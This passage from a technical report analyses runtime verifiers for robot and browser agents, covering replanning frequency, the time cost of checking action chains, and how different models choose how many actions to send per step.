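| | After 64 movements | 79.5% | 4.2 | 5.7 s |
| | After 64, or when the verifier objects | 90.9% | 6.7 | 8.8 s |
| Adaptive execution, real robot | After 16 movements | 65.8% | 25.4 | 84.4 s |
| | After 64 movements | 61.7% | 6.4 | 38.8 s |
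| | After 64, or when the verifier objects | 75.0% | 6.6 | 41.1 s |

The times in the first test cover only computation, while those in the second cover the whole task.

In the simulation, the verifier recovered about 70% of the success lost by planning further ahead, using little more than half the computing time of frequent planning. Frequent planning still succeeded most often. The verifier is described as checking before every movement, but the reported average of 13.3 checks per task is far too low for that, so it probably ran less often.

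The verifier needs to see the current state. On one of the three groups of tasks, the robot succeeded 83.0% of the time with the full verifier and 68.0% without any. When the verifier did not receive the latest camera image, success fell to 63.7%, which is lower than with no verifier.

On the real robot, the verifier raised success by 13 points over the fixed 64-movement plan while adding hardly any planner calls. The reported rates suggest about 20 attempts at each of six tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In a much larger simulated test with varied surroundings, the same verifier raised success only from 87.4% to 88.2%. Making a new plan every 16 movements with the same planner succeeded only 83.8% of the time, so more frequent planning is not always safer.

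This verifier also makes mistakes. The researchers compared its decisions with matched runs that had no verifier. Where it called for a new plan, 77.8% of the matched runs failed, so some of its interventions were probably unnecessary. Where it let the plan continue, 31.6% of the matched runs failed.

### From robots to browsers

A cheap check would change the cost model considerably. Suppose a check takes $v$ seconds, runs after every action in a chain and stops the chain at the first failure. The agent then needs one model call at the start and one more after each failure:

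$$C_{\text{watched}} = m\left(1+\frac{k(1-p)}{p}\right)+\frac{k(a+v)}{p}$$

With the earlier numbers and a half-second check, three actions take 16.3 seconds. That is about one second more than chaining without checks and less than half the time it takes to call the main model after every action. If the check is accurate, it saves time overall when a failed chain takes more than about 7 seconds to repair.

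Some of these checks are easier in a browser than on a robot. OpenWebRL's harness already compares the text in a field with what the agent typed, without using a model, but it reports the result only at the end of the chain. It could stop the chain as soon as a field contains the wrong text, before the agent presses Enter.

Other parts of the robot method transfer less well to browsers. A small deviation in a robot's movement usually has a small effect, so the distance between two movements is a useful warning sign. A click that lands a few pixels away may make no difference, or it may hit "Delete". A browser check should compare the page with the expected effect of the click, rather than compare click positions. A robot can also often correct its grip, but a check made after the agent clicks to place an order can't undo the order.

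Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed for checks that interpret a screenshot. Abrich's small visual model takes about half a second or less, but it missed most failures in the test on 120 runs.

Some screen-operating agents already check selectively. According to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents*, the phone agent MobileUse reflects on its actions only when needed, which cut the overhead of reflection to 10%. The survey also describes SenseAct, which attaches to each action a condition that should hold afterwards, so it calls its large model less often. Such savings are hard to compare because, as the survey notes, researchers have no common way of accounting for the overhead of verifiers. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) presents Chronotope, a system that handles changes that happen while the model is still working out a decision. When new evidence arrives, Chronotope updates the unfinished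 decision and keeps the parts that are still valid.

Any agent that can return a list of actions also chooses its own chain length, and models choose very differently. These are results from Aggarwal and colleagues on the same 50 desktop tasks:

| Model and reasoning setting | Actions per step | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 1.2 | 91.6% | 127.1 s |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 1.7 | 87.6% | 85.9 s |
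| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 2.8 | 91.6% | 126.8 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 3.3 | 90.8% | 89.5 s |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 4.6 | 89.6% | 443.7 s |

Gemini 3.8 Flash checked the screen after almost every action and still matched the score of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting. It also took about the same time, because its steps were less than half as long. A developer with a fast model can therefore have it check often without making tasks too slow.

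A sensible agent would also send shorter chains when a mistake is more likely or harder to undo, but the averages don't show this. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, all at their low settings, sent longer chains on OSWorld 2.0, a set of longer and harder tasks, than on the original tasks. Claude's average rose from 1.7 actions to 2.2. The harder tasks may contain more forms to fill in, where chaining is safe. To find out whether models send shorter chains before risky actions, researchers would have to compare the chains that lead up to a purchase or a deletion with other chains.
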